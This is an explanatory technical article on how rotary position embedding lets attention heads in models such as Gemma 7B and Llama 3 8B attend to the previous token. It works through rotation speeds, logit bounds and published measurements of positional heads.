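# How attention heads use fast and slow rotary frequencies to find the previous token

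## Attention heads, rotary position embedding and rotation speed

Most open language models keep track of word order with rotary position embedding (RoPE). A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes lists of numbers from each token. RoPE takes some of those numbers in pairs, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Some arrows turn one radian (about 57 degrees) per token, and others turn thousands of times more slowly. *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method, and Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 both use it.

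In *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* (2024), Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues studied Gemma 7B, a model that uses rotary position embedding. They reported that a few of its attention heads use the fastest rotations to pick out a token's own position or the one just before it. They suspect that the slow rotations are used to match tokens by content. Judging these claims takes a little arithmetic, mostly with dot products and cosines.

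### What an attention head computes

The components in question are attention heads, the parts of a transformer (the architecture behind these models) that move information from one token to another. A head derives three vectors from each token's current representation: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position i with the key at position j by taking their dot product, and divides by the square root of d, the number of coordinates in each vector. The result is the logit:

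logit(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

Some papers drop the division for brevity. A causal mask then sets the logit to minus infinity wherever j is greater than i, so that no token can attend to text that comes after it. Softmax turns the remaining logits into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1:

weight(i, j) = exp(logit(i, j)) / [exp(logit(i, 1)) + … + exp(logit(i, i))]

The head's output at position i is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. These weights depend only on the differences between logits. Jonasson (2025) points out in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the weights unchanged.

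Suppose a sequence has four tokens, BOS, I, ' and m, where BOS marks the beginning of the sequence and the rest spell "I'm". Suppose also that a head's logit depends only on the offset, which is the number of tokens back. In this example, we use invented logits of 1 at offset 0, 4 at offset 1 and 0 further back. They give the following weights, with one row for each query.

| Query at | on BOS | on I | on ' | on m |
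|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 1.000 | masked | masked | masked |
| I | 0.953 | 0.047 | masked | masked |
| ' | 0.017 | 0.936 | 0.047 | masked |
| m | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.920 | 0.046 |

Every token except BOS, which has no predecessor and can only attend to itself, puts over 90 per cent of its weight on the token before it, so this is a previous-token head. Its large weights lie just below the table's diagonal. A head with its large weights on the diagonal itself is a diagonal head. The weight on the previous token shrinks from row to row because every new token adds a term to the denominator. At position 1,000, the same logits would leave only about 5 per cent on the previous token. Keeping 90 per cent there would require a logit of about 9 instead of 4, so a previous-token head that works on long text needs logits that peak sharply at the previous token.

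### Why previous-token heads matter

A head that attends one token back does little by itself, but a later layer can use its output. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and, some pages later, "Mrs" again. Models guess that the next word is "Dalloway" using a two-step circuit. First, a previous-token head copies information about "Mrs" into the position of "Dalloway". Then, in a later layer, an induction head at the second "Mrs" attends to the position holding that information and copies "Dalloway" forward as the prediction. Without the first step, the induction head could find the earlier "Mrs" but not the word that followed it. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, call the two parts a forwarding head and a feature-matching head, and treat the circuit as central to a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. How the first head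 carries enough information is less clear. Wendler (2025), in *Notes on rotary positional embeddings (RoPE)*, asks whether one head can pass on the identity of every token, given vocabularies of 32,000 to over 100,000 tokens and a value vector of perhaps 128 numbers.

### One rotating pair

The plain dot product between a query and a key does not depend on the tokens' positions. Two copies of a word have identical keys in the first layer, so a head without positional information has to weight them equally. RoPE lets the head distinguish them by rotating each query and key by an angle that depends on its position.

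Consider a single pair, meaning two coordinates of the query and the matching two of the key. Drawn as an arrow, the query's part has length |q| and points at angle a, and the key's part has length |k| and points at angle b. Their dot product is |q| |k| cos(a − b). RoPE turns the query's arrow by i·g and the key's arrow by j·g, where g is the pair's fixed speed in radians per token. Lengths stay the same, the two angles become a + i·g and b + j·g, and the dot product becomes

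|q| |k| cos((a + i·g) − (b + j·g)) = |q| |k| cos(g·(i − j) + (a − b))

Position now affects the logit only through the offset, i − j. A given query at position 7 and a given key at position 6 produce the same logit as they would at positions 1,007 and 1,006. Each arrow encodes an absolute position, but comparing two arrows leaves only their relative position, as Su and colleagues intended. Wendler reaches the same result in matrix notation, where the two rotations combine into a single rotation by the difference in position. RoPE doesn't rotate the value vectors, so it affects where a head attends but has no direct effect on what the head copies from there.

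### The whole logit

A head has many pairs, and its dot product is the sum of theirs. With P pairs and offset Δ = i − j,

logit(i, j) = (1/√d) · Σ Aₚ cos(gₚ·Δ + φₚ), summed over p = 1, …, P

Here Aₚ is the amplitude of pair p (the length of its query part times the length of its key part), and φₚ is its phase, the angle between the two parts before any rotation. Cheng and colleagues call this a Fourier-like decomposition because it expresses a function of the offset as a sum of waves.

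In standard RoPE, the speeds gₚ are fixed before training and are the same in every head, while the amplitudes and phases depend on the learned weights and the tokens. If the amplitudes and phases hardly change from one token to the next, the logit depends almost entirely on the offset, and the head is essentially positional. If they do change, the logit also depends on content. The formula doesn't reserve the fast pairs for position or the slow pairs for content, so any such division has to come from training, and finding it requires measuring the trained model.

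A pair's rotation speed limits how strongly it can distinguish adjacent offsets. For a pair rotating at g radians per token, the contribution changes by at most 2 sin(g/2) times the amplitude from one offset to the next, whatever the phase. That is 0.96 of the amplitude at 1 radian per token, 0.10 at 0.1, and 0.0002 at 0.0002. The slowest of these pairs would need nearly 5,000 times the amplitude of the fastest to separate the previous token from its neighbours as strongly. Slow rotation helps with matching by content, however, because a matching token scores almost the same whether it lies 5 or 500 tokens back.

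Fast pairs have a drawback of their own. A wave repeats after a period of 2π/g tokens, which for the fastest pair is about 6.3. With its peak at offset 0, that pair is already back at 96 per cent of the peak at offset 6. Du, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *WavePrune*, call this position aliasing: offsets a full turn apart become hard to tell from each other. One fast pair cannot mark a unique position in a long text, and a head needs several pairs at different speeds that agree at one offset and disagree elsewhere. (How training can arrange that agreement at offset 1 is a matter of setting the phases.)

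### Speeds and periods in two models

Barbero and colleagues give the standard speeds as

gₚ = base^(−2(p − 1)/d)

where d is the number of coordinates per head, twice the number of pairs. Pair 1 turns at exactly 1 radian per token in every model that follows the formula. Each later pair is slower than the one before by a constant factor, about 0.93 in Gemma 7B and 0.81 in Llama 3 8B. Gemma 7B has 128 pairs per head and a base of 10,000. Llama 3 8B has 64 pairs and a base of 500,000. Putting those figures into the formula gives this table, with speeds in radians per token and periods in tokens.

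| Pair | Gemma 7B: speed | Gemma 7B: period | Llama 3 8B: speed | Llama 3 8B: period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6.3 | 1 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 6.8 | 0.81 | 7.7 |
| 12 | 0.45 | 14 | 0.10 | 60 |
| 17 | 0.32 | 20 | 0.038 | 167 |
| 33 | 0.1 | 63 | 0.0014 | 4,440 |
| 64 | 0.011 | 585 | 0.0000025 | 2.6 million |
| 97 | 0.001 | 6,280 | no such pair | |
| 119 | 0.0002 | 30,600 | no such pair | |
| 128 | 0.00011 | 58,500 | no such pair | |

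Pair 1 turns at the same speed in both models, but almost all later pairs differ. Pair 33 turns about 70 times faster in Gemma 7B than in Llama 3 8B, where pair 12 is the closest match to the speed of Gemma's pair 33. Pairs at the same relative position also differ. The pair halfway down the list turns at 0.01 radians per token in Gemma 7B (pair 65) and 0.0014 in Llama 3 8B (pair 33). Llama 3 8B also has far fewer fast pairs, with 12 turning at roughly 0.1 radians per token or faster, against 33 in Gemma 7B. Rotation is slower still in Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba. Du and colleagues give its base as 1,000,000, so pair 33 would turn at 0.001 radians per token in a head of 64 pairs.

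Whether a pair counts as slow also depends on the length of the text. Barbero and colleagues calculate that pair 119 of Gemma 7B rotates about 1.64 radians, roughly a quarter of a circle, over the model's whole context of about 8,000 tokens. By the same calculation, pairs 101 to 128 never complete a turn within that context.

Labels such as "high frequency" therefore need a rotation speed alongside them. Cheng and colleagues split 64 pairs into three groups, and their high-frequency group runs from pair 1 to pair 21. With Llama 3 8B's base, the speeds in that group range from 1 radian per token down to 0.017, which is a period of about 380 tokens. Pair 21 has the same label as pair 1, even though its rotation barely distinguishes one token from the next.

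Papers also number the pairs differently, though this is a smaller problem. Jonasson counts from 0, as do Du and colleagues, so Jonasson's feature 12 is pair 13 in a count from 1. Cheng and colleagues count from 1 but omit the "− 1" from the exponent. Taken literally, their formula would make the first rotation speed slightly less than 1 radian per token. Software packages also differ in which coordinates they pair.

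### Rotation speed and the spectrum of an attention pattern

Most of these papers use "frequency" to mean rotation speed, which can be computed from a model's rotary base and head size without running the model. A smaller group of papers uses the word for a measurement of attention weights on actual text, taken after softmax.

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2024), in *Beyond Position*, use the second kind. They apply a Fourier transform to a head's attention weights over token positions and measure how much of the power falls into a low, a middle and a high band. *Momentum Attention* (2026) also applies a Fourier transform to attention weights and calls the result an attention spectrum. Ruscio and colleagues define their bands as fractions of the Nyquist frequency, the fastest oscillation that can be measured with one sample per token, which is half a cycle or π radians per token. Their high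 band starts at three quarters of that, about 2.4 radians per token, which is faster than any rotary pair turns. The middle band starts at about 0.79 radians per token and contains only pairs 1 to 4 of Gemma 7B and pairs 1 and 2 of Llama 3 8B. All other pairs in both models fall into the low band, including many that Barbero and colleagues or Cheng and colleagues would call high-frequency.

Attention patterns can still have power in the high band, because softmax exaggerates peaks. If a head puts all its weight on a single token, the pattern is a spike, with its power spread evenly over all frequencies. A perfect previous-token head would thus have half its power in the middle band and a quarter in the high band, even though none of its pairs turns faster than 1 radian per token. Ruscio and colleagues report that the low band holds 60 to 80 per cent of the power in the attention patterns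 they studied. This share reflects how broad and smooth the patterns are, and is not evidence that the slow rotary pairs dominate the logits.

The two quantities are related. *AdaRoPE* (2026) describes a one-layer, one-head transformer that, when trained on synthetic data, came to use only a narrow range of its rotary speeds. The paper explains this with a standard result of Fourier analysis: the wider the window of tokens a head must cover, the lower the frequencies it needs. A head with a narrow target, such as the previous token, should therefore benefit from fast pairs, though the result gives only a range of speeds, not particular pairs.

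## How rotation can make a head attend to the previous token

Because the same logits leave less weight on the previous token as a text grows, a definition of a previous-token head has to mention length as well as weight. Barbero and colleagues give one that does. Pick a tolerance ε, as small as you like, and a maximum length N. A head has a diagonal pattern if

weight(i, i) > 1 − ε for every position i from 1 to N

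and a previous-token pattern if

weight(i, i − 1) > 1 − ε for every position i from 2 to N

The previous-token condition starts at position 2 because the first token has no predecessor, an exception missing from the published definition. Both conditions must hold whatever the tokens are. In the paper's phrase, a head "can learn" a pattern if, for each choice of ε and N, some setting of its weights satisfies the condition. The weights can depend on ε and N, so a longer text or a stricter tolerance may require larger weights. The definition does not cover training, despite the word "learn".

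It helps to restate the condition in logits. Suppose the logit at the chosen offset leads every other logit by at least G. At position N there are N − 1 rivals, so the weight on the chosen token is at least

1 / (1 + (N − 1)·exp(−G))

A weight of 90 per cent requires a lead of about 9 at 1,000 tokens and 11.2 at 8,000, so making the context eight times longer adds only about 2 to the lead. Raising the weight to 99 per cent at 8,000 tokens requires a lead of 13.6. The remaining questions are whether rotation can produce a lead of ten or so at offset 1, and how long the queries and keys must be to get it.

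### The older view: attention that fades with distance

Su and colleagues wrote that, with RoPE, the dot product of a query and a key decays as the distance between them grows, and that this suits language because distant tokens should have less to do with each other. This decay alone could not explain previous-token heads, because a logit that only falls with distance is always higher for the token itself (offset 0) than for the previous token (offset 1).

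The decay does occur in one case, when the query and the key are the same vector, so that their arrows point the same way in every pair before rotation. All the phases are then zero, and the logit is a sum of cosines that all equal 1 at offset 0. As the offset grows, the cosines of the fast pairs fall out of step and begin to cancel, followed by those of the medium pairs, while those of the slowest pairs stay near 1. If all 128 pairs of a head in Gemma 7B had equal amplitudes, the logit would be 0.97 of its peak at offset 1, 0.74 at offset 6 and 0.53 at offset 44.

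A head that looks for tokens similar to the current one comes close to this case. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) models a similar token as one whose key equals the query plus a little random noise, and compares the attention it gets with the attention a random token gets. The similar token's advantage is proportional to the same sum of cosines and shrinks with distance. With a very small base, the sum is negative at some distances, where a random token would score higher than a similar one.

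The general claim is another matter. The proof in *RoFormer* puts a ceiling on the size of the dot product and then points out that the ceiling comes down with distance. It treats each pair's contribution before rotation as an arrow hₚ, with the pair's amplitude as its length and the pair's phase as its angle, and regroups the sum to get

ceiling(Δ) = (largest |hₚ₊₁ − hₚ|) × (|S₁| + … + |S_P|)

Here Sⱼ is the sum of the first j unit arrows, each turned through Δ steps at its own speed. The left-hand factor depends on the query and the key, and only the right-hand factor depends on distance. Su and colleagues plot the right-hand factor, divided by the number of pairs, for distances up to 250 tokens. It falls from about 20 to about 8 by the end of that range.

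A falling upper bound doesn't force the logit to fall, and this bound is far above the values the logit can reach. In the simplest case, every pair contributes the same arrow h, and the logit before the usual scaling can't exceed P·|h|, its value when all P pairs agree completely. At 250 tokens the bound is still about eight times that maximum. The logit does decay for identical, aligned vectors, but this follows from adding up the cosines directly, not from the bound. Li and Zhang (2025) also note in *ID-Align* that the inequality is not tight.

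Later papers vary in how carefully they repeat the claim. *CoPE* (2026) correctly describes long-term decay as a falling upper bound on the attention score. *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026), published a month later, lists long-term decay among RoPE's properties without mentioning the bound. The difference matters in practice because model builders have justified raising the base from 10,000 to 500,000 by saying that it slows the decay.

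### Two counterexamples, and a reply

Barbero and colleagues answer the decay claim with two propositions. Their Proposition 3.1 says that for any non-zero query and any distance r, there is a key whose weight is largest at distance r. The recipe is to copy the query and turn each pair forward by r steps at that pair's own speed. With that key at every position, the logit at offset Δ is, up to scaling,

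Σ |qₚ|² cos(gₚ·(Δ − r))

At Δ = r every cosine equals 1. This happens at no other offset, because it would require a whole number of steps to add up to an exact number of full turns. That is impossible because RoPE's speeds are algebraic numbers (roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients) and π is not. A head can have its peak at offset 1 or 500 as easily as at offset 0.

The proposition is also consistent with the falling upper bound. Rotating the key changes the arrows hₚ, so neighbouring arrows differ more than they did when they all pointed the same way. This increases the left-hand factor and raises the bound enough to allow the peak.

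Proposition 3.2 shows that if the coordinates of the query and the key are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one, their expected dot product is zero at every distance. This is because rotating such a vector gives another vector with the same distribution, and the expected product of two independent quantities with mean zero is zero. In a synthetic test, Barbero and colleagues found that the logits fall with distance when every query and key is a vector of ones, but not when each position gets a fresh random vector. They also found no clear decay when they drew one random query and one random key and repeated them along the whole sequence. So for the logits to decay, the query and key have to be aligned as well as constant across positions.

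Li and Zhang object that the result of Proposition 3.2 depends on the zero means. If the query and the key have non-zero means, the expected dot product is the dot product of the two means after rotation, which can rise or fall with distance depending on the means. This is right, and it undermines a general claim of decay as much as a general claim of no decay. Li and Zhang also randomly chose query-key pairs in each layer from passages of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They held the vectors fixed, increased the distance between them from zero and averaged the dot products. The average fell with distance, and they conclude that trained language models do show the decay.

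That result is compatible with previous-token heads, because it describes RoPE's effect on a typical query and key, and these heads are atypical. An average over many query-key pairs can fall as the offset grows even if a few heads in the layer peak sharply at offset 1.

Neither idealisation describes real vectors well. In *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined queries and keys in Llama 3 8B, with checks on Gemma 7B and OLMo 7B. Within a head, the keys bunch tightly around one direction and the queries around another. Before rotation, the average cosine between a query and a key is slightly negative, whereas identical vectors would give a cosine of 1. In Llama 3 8B, a single direction accounts on average for over 75 per cent of the vectors' spread around the origin, whereas an even scatter over 128 coordinates would give each direction less than 1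 per cent. Rotation pushes the two bunches further apart as the text lengthens, up to the length the model saw in training. So average logits in a trained model can fall with distance because the queries and keys start out somewhat opposed and become more so, which is a different reason from the one in *RoFormer*.

### Why a head without rotation fails

Proposition 5.2 shows that without any positional encoding (NoPE), no choice of query and key weights lets a head find the previous token. The proof uses the three-token sequence BOS, "the", "the". For a head in the first layer, the two copies of "the" have identical keys, so they get the same logit for every query.

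The query at position 3 gives equal attention to its own position and the previous one, because both hold copies of the same token, and equal tokens have equal keys whatever the head's learned weights. BOS also takes a positive share, so each copy gets less than half. The diagonal pattern requires more than 1 − ε on the current position, and the previous-token pattern requires more than 1 − ε on the previous one, so the head can produce neither when ε is a half or less. In a run of ten copies, each gets at most a tenth of the attention.

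Barbero and colleagues state explicitly that the argument covers only one head working alone on identical inputs. In a stack of layers, the second "the" can attend to one more token than the first, so an earlier head can make their representations differ. Other work shows that a stack can recover position through the causal mask. But a first-layer head has no earlier head to help it, and Gemma 7B has positional heads in its first layer.

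### Building the head from rotations

With RoPE, the two copies of "the" have different keys after rotation, and Theorem 5.3 uses this difference to build both patterns. The construction starts with one pair that rotates by g radians per token. For a diagonal head, every token has the same query and the same key, and the query equals the key. The logit is then A cos(g·Δ), which peaks at offset 0, so each token attends most strongly to itself. This is the aligned case, in which attention does decay from its peak.

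A head can attend to the previous token if all its queries equal the same arrow and all its keys equal that arrow turned forward by one step, g. RoPE turns the key at position i − 1 by another i − 1 steps, for a total of i. It also turns the query at position i by i steps, so the two arrows line up.

A numerical case makes this easier to see. Let g be 1 radian, let the query arrow start at angle 0 and let the keys start at angle 1. The query at position 10 ends up at 10 radians. These are the keys it meets:

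| Key at position | Offset | Key's angle after rotation | Angle between query and key | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 11 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 7 | 3 | 8 | 2 | −0.42 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 0.96 |

In general the logit is A cos(g·(Δ − 1)), which is the diagonal head's curve shifted by one token. The same method works with many pairs, except that each pair turns its part of the key by its own step, so pair p must have phase φₚ = −gₚ.

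The last step of the proof fixes the text length N, which leaves finitely many other offsets, each scoring below the peak by some positive amount. Lengthening the queries and keys multiplies all these gaps by the same factor, so long enough vectors make even the smallest gap as large as ε requires, and the weight on the chosen offset approaches 1. N must be fixed because in an unlimited text a pair comes back arbitrarily close to its peak, so no finite vector length would be enough.

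The construction assumes that every token produces the same query and the same key, which sounds odd for vectors computed from tokens. Wendler explains how it could happen, in a previous-token head of the same kind that he built by hand. He supposes that one coordinate of every token's representation has the same value, either because the designers put a constant there or because earlier layers learned to write one. The head reads that coordinate and ignores the rest. Its keys come out as 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on for every token, and its queries are the same vector turned back by one step and multiplied by a strength α. (Turning the queries back amounts to the same thing as turning the keys forward.)

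Wendler tried the head on sequences of 20 tokens, with 64 coordinates per head and α set to 1, 10 and 100. After the standard division by √d, the previous token's score exceeds its neighbours' scores by a little more than 1 for α = 10 and by about 13 for α = 100, so only α = 100 gives a sharp head. He remarks that real previous-token heads usually look like the α = 100 head.

A head doesn't have to ignore content entirely to attend to the previous token. If differences between tokens change any logit by at most c, the previous token's lead shrinks by at most 2c. A head with a lead of 13 can therefore tolerate changes of 1 or 2 and still put nearly all its weight on the previous token in a text of moderate length. The tight bunches that Wertheimer and colleagues found suggest that nearly constant queries and keys are common, though their averages over layers and heads don't show which heads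 are positional.

### How strong the logits must be

Theorem 5.3 holds for any rotation speed above zero. It applies to a pair turning at 0.0001 radians per token as well as to one turning at 1 radian per token, so it doesn't by itself explain why previous-token heads would use fast pairs.

Call A, the amplitude after division by √d, the strength of a pair. At offset 1 the constructed logit is A, and at offsets 0 and 2 it is A cos g. The lead over the neighbours is therefore A(1 − cos g). A lead of 5, which would leave each neighbour with less than 1 per cent of the previous token's weight, requires these strengths:

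| Speed (radians per token) | Lead per unit of strength | Strength needed for a lead of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 100,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000000005 | 1 billion |

In a head with 256 coordinates, like those of Gemma 7B, the query and key must each be about 13 units long to produce a strength of 11, and about 126,000 units long to produce a strength of a billion.

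A pair that rotates ten times slower needs a hundred times the amplitude to favor offset 1 over its neighbors by the same margin. The most a pair's score can change between adjacent offsets falls only tenfold, but a pair that peaks at offset 1 changes by much less than that maximum because a cosine is flat near its peak. Shifting the phase so that offset 1 falls on the steep, rising part of the wave would increase its margin over offset 0, but offset 2 would then score higher than offset 1.

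A short calculation shows that no choice of phases gets round this. For any wave of speed g and any phase,

logit(0) + logit(2) = 2 cos(g) · logit(1)

where the numbers in brackets are now offsets. The two leads, over offset 0 and over offset 2, therefore add up to 2(1 − cos g)·logit(1), and logit(1) is at most A. The smaller of the two can't be more than A(1 − cos g), which is what the construction already achieves. With several pairs the limits add, giving at most the sum of Aₚ(1 − cos gₚ). So long as the keys don't vary, the phases in Theorem 5.3 are the best available for separating the previous token from both its neighbours.

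This means that a head needs some fast pairs. Suppose it needs a lead of 10 and its pairs have a total strength of 50. Each unit of strength must then yield 0.2 of lead on average, and a pair has to turn at 0.64 radians per token or faster to reach that. Seven pairs in Gemma 7B are fast enough, but only three in Llama 3 8B are. Slower pairs can contribute, but faster ones have to make up the shortfall.

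### Why one fast pair is not enough

Fast pairs need little strength to separate the previous token from its neighbours, but position aliasing brings their cosine back near its peak at offsets further back, sometimes much nearer than the 0.96 at offset 7. At offset 45, the pair that turns at 1 radian per token has turned 44 radians past its peak, which is almost exactly seven full turns, and the cosine is 0.9998. The pair would need a strength of about 32,000 to give the previous token a lead of 5 over offset 45. At offset 711, it has turned 710 radians past its peak, which is very nearly 113 full turns, and the required strength is about 2.8 billion. In a text longer than 711 tokens, the fastest pair on its own therefore needs more strength to separate the previous token from offset 711 than a pair 10,000 times slower needs to separate it from its neighbours.

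Adding pairs that rotate at other speeds breaks up these repeats. The next table gives the logit as a fraction of its peak for different groups of pairs in Gemma 7B. Within each group, the pairs share the strength equally and all peak at offset 1. The bottom row gives the total strength needed for the logit at offset 1 to exceed the logit at every other listed offset by at least 5.

| Offset | Pair 1 only | Pairs 1 to 4 | Pairs 1 to 33 | All 128 pairs |
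|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| 45 | 0.9998 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| Strength needed | 32,000 | 40 | 47 | 180 |

Three more pairs bring the fraction at offset 45 down from 0.9998 to 0.08. Some repetition remains, since the four pairs nearly agree again at offset 8, one token later than pair 1 does, and the fraction there is 0.88. Because there are so few waves, a long enough text will contain a closer match. The 33 pairs that turn at 0.1 radians per token or faster do much better. Apart from the previous token itself, their highest fraction among these offsets is 0.89, at its immediate neighbours, and the fractions at the other offsets in the table are much lower.

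Using all 128 pairs equally also makes the neighbours the closest rivals, but at nearly four times the cost of the fastest 33. The slow pairs take up strength and give almost the same logit to every nearby token. An economical previous-token head would therefore spread its strength over a range of fast pairs and leave the slow ones nearly unused. (Cheng and colleagues state a more general condition under which such waves add up to a spike at one offset.)

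### From a possible head to a trained one

Theorem 5.3 shows that a single head with RoPE can attend to the previous token arbitrarily sharply in sequences up to any fixed length, and Proposition 5.2 shows that a single head without positional encoding can't. The theorem doesn't show that training finds this solution. A model could instead build its previous-token heads over several layers, let them depend partly on content, or do without them. Treating long queries and keys as a disadvantage is also an assumption, which is plausible but not part of the theorem.

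If a head is built this way, its queries and keys should have most of their length in the fast pairs. Its logit at offset 1 should also be close to |q||k|/√d, the largest value that vectors of those lengths allow, because the rotated query and key would point in nearly the same direction. At offset 0, the logit should be well below that maximum. Barbero and colleagues measured both the lengths and the logits in Gemma 7B.

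## Positional heads in Gemma 7B

In a study published in October 2024, Barbero and colleagues proposed that fast pairs serve position and slow pairs serve content. Adding one word between two tokens turns the fastest pair by another radian, which can change its contribution completely, so this pair should supply little more than noise to a head that matches content. They therefore investigated whether a trained model uses the fastest pairs at all, and if so for what. Later studies have tested their answer by altering trained heads, which the 2024 study did not do.

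### Measuring the length of each pair

A pair's contribution to the dot product always lies between plus and minus its amplitude, so a pair with short arrows can't have a large effect, whatever the angle between them. Barbero and colleagues therefore measured how much the model uses a pair by the average length of its query part and key part.

The researchers ran ten Shakespeare quotations through Gemma 7B and averaged each pair's length over the quotations and the 16 heads in each layer. The slow pairs were longest in every layer. Most fast pairs were short, with the clearest exceptions in the first and last layers. The pairs in between were also short, but their lengths were not zero, and the researchers acknowledge in the paper's limitations that these pairs could still play a part.

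The sample is small, with ten quotations from one author, but the appendix adds the query lengths for an Italian prompt, a Chinese prompt, some Python code and additions of two large integers, and the pattern barely changes. The value vectors, which RoPE doesn't rotate, serve as a control. Their lengths aren't concentrated in any part of the list, so rotation is the likely cause of the pattern in the queries and keys. Barbero and colleagues conclude that training shrinks the pairs whose contributions are mostly noise. They then proposed p-RoPE, which leaves the slowest pairs unrotated. Google has since done something similar in Gemma 4, where the layers that attend to the whole text rotate only the first 25 per cent of the pairs, according to *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026).

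Length can be misleading, though, because a pair's ability to separate neighbouring positions also depends on how fast it turns. Suppose, as an invented example, that a Gemma 7B head has 256 coordinates, so √d is 16, and that one of its slow pairs turns at 0.0002 radians per token. If the pair's query and key parts are both 12 units long, its strength is 144/16 = 9, but its contribution changes by at most 0.0018 from one offset to the next. A fast pair that turns at 1 radian per token, with parts only 5 units long, has a strength of about 1.6, but its contribution can change by 1.5. The slow pair would look more than twice as important on a plot of lengths, even though the fast pair can separate neighbouring positions about 800 times as strongly.

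The slow pair's length may serve another purpose, such as telling one kind of token from another, or the pair may add the same amount to every logit, which softmax ignores. The average length can't distinguish these cases. Jonasson found that unusually large query and key features tied to particular rotary speeds recur across layers, heads and model architectures, so long slow pairs may be a common by-product of training with RoPE, whatever a given head does with them. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) ranks a head's coordinates separately by the size of their query weights and by rotation speed, then tests which ranking matters causally.

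Averaging over 16 heads could also easily hide a positional head in a middle layer. If one head in a layer had long fast pairs and the other 15 had none, the layer's average length for those pairs would be only a sixteenth of that head's.

### The heads that use fast pairs

Barbero and colleagues plotted each first-layer head separately. Heads 5 and 8 stand out for their long fast pairs, especially in the keys. Their attention patterns are also unusual. Head 5 is a diagonal head and head 8 is a previous-token head, and both patterns look the same whatever the words are. A diagonal head in the last layer also has most of its length in the fastest pairs.

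Barbero and colleagues call looking for long fast pairs a "remarkably consistent" way to find positional heads, but they report no count of hits and misses. Cheng and colleagues later compiled lists that allow a rough check. They listed heads that put an average of at least a tenth of their weight on one fixed offset in texts of 6,000 tokens, where an even spread would put less than a thousandth on most offsets. In Gemma 7B's first layer, 11 of the 16 heads qualify at offset 0 or offset 1. Barbero and colleagues therefore found two very sharp heads by looking for long fast pairs, but several weaker ones did not stand out on their plot.

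Two first-layer heads appear in both studies under different numbers. Cheng and colleagues count from 0, so their heads 4 and 7 are heads 5 and 8 in a count from 1. These are their strongest first-layer heads at offsets 0 and 1, with average weights of 1.000 and 0.904 on those offsets. The head numbered 5 in a count from 0 isn't on the lists, which supports the match. The diagonal head in the last layer is probably the one that both papers call layer 27, head 8, which also puts an average weight of 1.000 on offset 0.

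Previous-token heads have a clear purpose, since induction depends on them, but the purpose of diagonal heads, which attend only to the token itself, is less clear. Every layer already passes each token's representation forward through a residual connection, which adds the layer's output to its input. A diagonal head seems to do much the same, except that it multiplies the representation by its own learned weights before adding the result. Barbero and colleagues leave the question open and suggest that the pattern may be a training "bug". An isolated accident in one head wouldn't explain why diagonal attention is also common in the last layer, where 12 of the 16 heads meet the one-tenth threshold at offset 0 in the lists by Cheng and colleagues.

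### Comparing the logits with their upper bound

To see whether these heads resemble the construction in Theorem 5.3, Barbero and colleagues compared the actual logits at offsets 0 and 1 with the upper bound on the logit, |q||k|/√d, for the first few tokens of a text. The table below gives their figures for four of these tokens, rounded to whole numbers.

| Head | Quantity | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 5 | Token 6 |
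|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, head 5 (diagonal) | Upper bound | 204 | 484 | 131 | 169 |
| | Logit at offset 0 | 157 | 383 | 92 | 137 |
| | Logit at offset 1 | 77 | 82 | 45 | 73 |
| Last layer, head 8 (diagonal) | Upper bound | 112 | 52 | 67 | 116 |
| | Logit at offset 0 | 97 | 46 | 54 | 105 |
| | Logit at offset 1 | 33 | 29 | 20 | 20 |
| First layer, head 8 (previous token) | Upper bound | 79 | 102 | 55 | 57 |
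| | Logit at offset 0 | 5 | −1 | 5 | 2 |
| | Logit at offset 1 | 35 | 19 | 19 | 17 |

At offset 0, the diagonal head in the first layer reaches between 70 and 81 per cent of its bound, including 383 out of 484 for token 3. The diagonal head in the last layer reaches 80 to 91 per cent. Two random vectors with 256 coordinates would have a dot product close to zero, so these percentages indicate strong alignment.

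Barbero and colleagues note that no pair in the last-layer head has a query or key part longer than 10 units, so each pair adds at most 100/16, or about 6, to the logit. If the same limit holds for token 6, a bound of 116 requires at least 19 pairs, so the head must spread its length over many speeds. A head that used no more length than necessary would also spread it this way to avoid position aliasing.

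Still, a good fit at offset 0 is not conclusive evidence of positional attention, because a token's query and key both come from the same representation. They would also be aligned in a head that matched each token with copies of itself, and that head would also score lower at offset 1 whenever the previous token was a different word. Some of this matching seems to be happening here. If every token had the same query and the same key, as in Theorem 5.3, the logit at offset 1 could not fall below cos 1, or 54 per cent, of the bound, because no pair turns by more than 1 radian per token. In the table it falls below that level in seven of the eight cases, and is as low as 17 per cent. The keys must therefore differ between tokens in length, direction or both. Testing the first-layer head on a text made of one repeated word would distinguish the two explanations, since only rotation could then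 make the head favour the token itself.

For the previous-token head the relevant row is offset 1, where the logits fall much further below their upper bounds. They come closest early in the text, reaching 31 out of 77 for token 1, where the logit at offset 0 is only 3, and 35 out of 79 for token 2. For token 3 the logit is 19 out of 102. But a head can be very sharp without coming near its upper bound, because sharpness depends on the gap between offsets. Over the first seven tokens, the previous token's logit is between 11 and 30 higher than the current token's own, and even the smallest of these gaps gives the previous token about 40,000 times the weight of the current one.

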